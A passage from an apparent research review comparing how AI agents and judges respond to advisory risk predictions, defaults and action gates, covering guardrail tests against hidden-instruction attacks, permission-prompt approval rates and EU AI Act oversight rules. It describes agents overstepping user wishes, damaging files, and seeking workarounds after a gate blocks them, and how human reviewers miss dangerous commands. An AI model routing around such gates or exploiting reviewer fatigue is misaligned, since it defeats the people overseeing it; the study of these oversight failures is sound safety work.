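The experiment supports a narrower claim than Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that agents do not faithfully use what the predictions contain. They base that conclusion on safety staying high when the explanation was meaningless, but the gate could still block risky actions, so Qwen did not need the explanation to stay within the limits. Qwen's completion score fell by more than 10 points without a real explanation, which suggests that it had been using the text to find an acceptable way to finish the job. GLM showed the same pattern. For Gemini, irrelevant text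 lowered both the safety and completion scores.

A safety score means little on its own, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. When the predictions were reversed, the gate blocked actions that the predictor had considered safe, so the agents could do little. Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of only 4.7.

The trial runs raised Gemini's safety by about 10 points compared with ordinary predictions, and task completion also rose slightly. Better information can therefore improve safety without reducing task completion. For Qwen and GLM, safety was about the same as with ordinary predictions. A trial run tests only the next action, and the agent can still break a rule later.

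None of these tests corrupted the advice while leaving the agent free to ignore it, so they cannot show how carefully an agent reads a warning that nothing enforces.

### Warnings that leave the action unchanged

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that question. It tested existing guardrails, which are models that check an agent's plans for danger, on tasks containing hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from what its user wanted. The guardrails detected an average of 58.57 percent of these attacks and stopped less than 37.26 percent of the ones they detected, which is at most 22 of every 100 attacks. Agents almost never finished the original task after a detected attack.

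Sun and colleagues' own guardrail, which approves a plan, refuses it, or returns it with specific feedback, did much better. Averaged over four agents, the attacks succeeded 10.42 percent of the time with this guardrail and 74.45 percent without any guardrail. The agents completed 68.60 percent of the original tasks, up from 28.45 percent.

This method blocks any action the guardrail hasn't approved, so its results are not evidence that better-written advice works. The guardrail checks every revised plan, up to three times. After 93.4 percent of requests for a revision, it either approved or refused the next plan.

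The feedback did seem to help agents finish their work. Sun and colleagues ran the same loop with an untrained version of the guardrail, which refused far more often. Attacks succeeded about 5 percent of the time, but agents completed only 26 percent of the tasks. With the trained guardrail, agents completed many more tasks, though somewhat more attacks succeeded. Training changed both which plans the guardrail refused and what the feedback said, so the wording may explain only part of the improvement.

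A gate's effect also depends on what it can detect. Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested a guardrail made by their own company on 400 scenarios with each of four language models. Agents carried out unsafe actions in 10.6 percent of runs without the guardrail and in 7.7 percent, nearly three-quarters of the original rate, when it checked each action first. Letting agents revise their plans lowered the rate to 7.1 percent, but this further drop was not statistically significant. The completion rate stayed at about 70 to 71 percent in all three conditions.

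The best check also varied by model. Checking the agent's written text lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe rate from 8.0 to 2.4 percent, while checking its proposed actions lowered the rate only to 6.8 percent. Verma and colleagues suggest that this model tends not to act when it has refused in writing. Checking actions worked better for the other three models.

### Preset options and language models

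Instead of using a prediction or a gate, a developer could also make the safer choice the default, as the Bronx clinics did with painkiller quantities. Defaults affect what language models choose, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the default is worded.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven language models on two games. In one of them, four players share a resource, and each decides how many tokens to take from it, from 0 to 30. The researchers filled in a number and told the model that it could choose another. They then measured

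pull = probability of choosing the number when it is filled in − probability of choosing it otherwise

This is an effect in the same sense as for bail decisions, not an agreement rate. It could be calculated for a single decision because the researchers chose models that let them see the probability of each possible answer.

In the resource game, every default number tested pulled the models' choices toward it on average, even 26, which no sensible strategy would produce. In both games, the pull was weaker when the prompt told the model to "select whatever number you prefer." The same model could follow a default closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Attributing the number to "the system" strengthened the pull in the resource game, but not in the other game, where players contribute to a common fund.

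Defaults also had a larger effect when they conflicted with the model's usual choice, partly because less common choices have more room to increase. If a model already chooses a number 70 percent of the time, making it the default can raise that rate by at most 30 percentage points.

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which agents chose among baskets of prizes that can differ in value. In half of the games, the default was the basket with the most prizes, and the other half had no default. According to Montero-Porras and colleagues, this line of research found that agents can respond much more strongly than people to defaults and other nudges. Accepting the default in this experiment was often reasonable, though, because it was the best basket whenever the prizes were worth the same.

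These experiments differ greatly from a situation in which an agent is about to delete a database. Montero-Porras and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it and told the models they were in a behavioral experiment. An agent with time to reason about a consequential action might rely less on a preset number. Every version of the prompt also combined a preset number with some wording, so the study, like the Bronx trial, cannot separate the effect of a default from that of advice.

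### How agents compare with judges

Some evidence suggests that AI agents react to advice without becoming safer. Judges appear to differ in mostly leaving their decisions unchanged, but much of that contrast comes from how researchers count reactions.

A commissioner who changes a decision replaces one bond with another, whereas an agent that alters one field on a form is still counted as changing its action. The rate of about 90 percent also covers only the occasions when an agent asked for advice. In more than half of the office tasks, the agents never asked, which makes them look more like the Pennsylvania judges who ignored their sentencing tool.

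Judges in Dane County also responded to advice without better results, but bail may have had little influence on what defendants did later. In the agent tests, the agent itself commits the violation, so changing the right action would have prevented it. The problem must be which actions the agents changed or the predictions they received.

Agents seem to differ from people most in their sensitivity to wording. Rewording had little effect on Chrome users or in mock bail cases, but with language models, a small change in one sentence can make a default effective or nearly useless. Developers who find that advice works for one model should therefore retest it after changing the model or the prompt.

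Some of the reasons that judges follow or reject scores have no obvious counterpart in these experiments. For example, Kentucky's presumption may have protected judges from voters, but agents do not stand for reelection.

Researchers can also save the state of an agent's task just before an action, then continue from that point many times with the advice and many times without it. No court could run this experiment, which would give estimates of both D(1) and D(0) for a single case. Zhao and colleagues copied the state of the task for their trial runs, but report the effect of advice only as averages over complete runs.

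### People who approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask a person for permission before a risky step. These prompts usually show the action without a score or recommendation. The default is to block the action until the person approves it, as it is when a browser blocks a page, but people nearly always approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent. Users reject the agent's plans for a whole piece of work much more often, 39 percent of the time.

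A 97 percent approval rate does not show that people are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent to which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send such requests. According to OpenAI, this reviewer approves around 99 percent of the actions it checks, and boredom cannot explain that rate. To test whether a reviewer is paying attention, someone has to include requests that should be refused.

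Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a dangerous command. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, with no risk that the command would run. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated gate blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
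|---|---|---|
| Gate blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Gate allowed | 6 | 110 |

The gate missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects. Developers protecting their own files might do considerably better than 13.6 percent, just as browser users heeded warnings more often outside the laboratory.

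Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. This looks like alert fatigue, and the evidence is more direct than in most hospital studies because every command was dangerous. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a language model to grade the harm. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions with the gate. Users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

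In the earlier article, Anthropic reports that the gate blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic concedes that the gate may make things worse for someone who reviews every action carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports another test in which automated permission systems missed some unauthorized actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

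When Anthropic's gate blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and lets it try something else. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it escalates to the user. OpenAI likewise instructs its agent to find a substantially safer route after a denial, or to stop and ask. A blocked agent can therefore look for another way to do the same thing, and safety depends on whether the gate detects the workaround.

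Human reviewers may lack the information to judge an action, even when they pay attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, with a few reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information from outside it, such as from an earlier step.

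### What European law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate," to stop the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. The Act mentions automation bias especially for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

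The Act therefore protects people's freedom to disregard a score, which is what makes the score advisory. But it does not specify how often they should use that freedom, or require anyone to show that they use it well. The testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands even though they were free to reject all of them.

Making people aware of over-reliance may also do little to reduce it. Chrome users responded far more to a new design than to a clearer explanation. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does too little about design and context as causes of over-reliance. Even extensive training can fail if an employer expects workers to answer hundreds of prompts a day.

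Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate. Two inattentive reviewers can still miss most errors. If each independently caught 13.6 percent of errors, together they would catch 25 percent.
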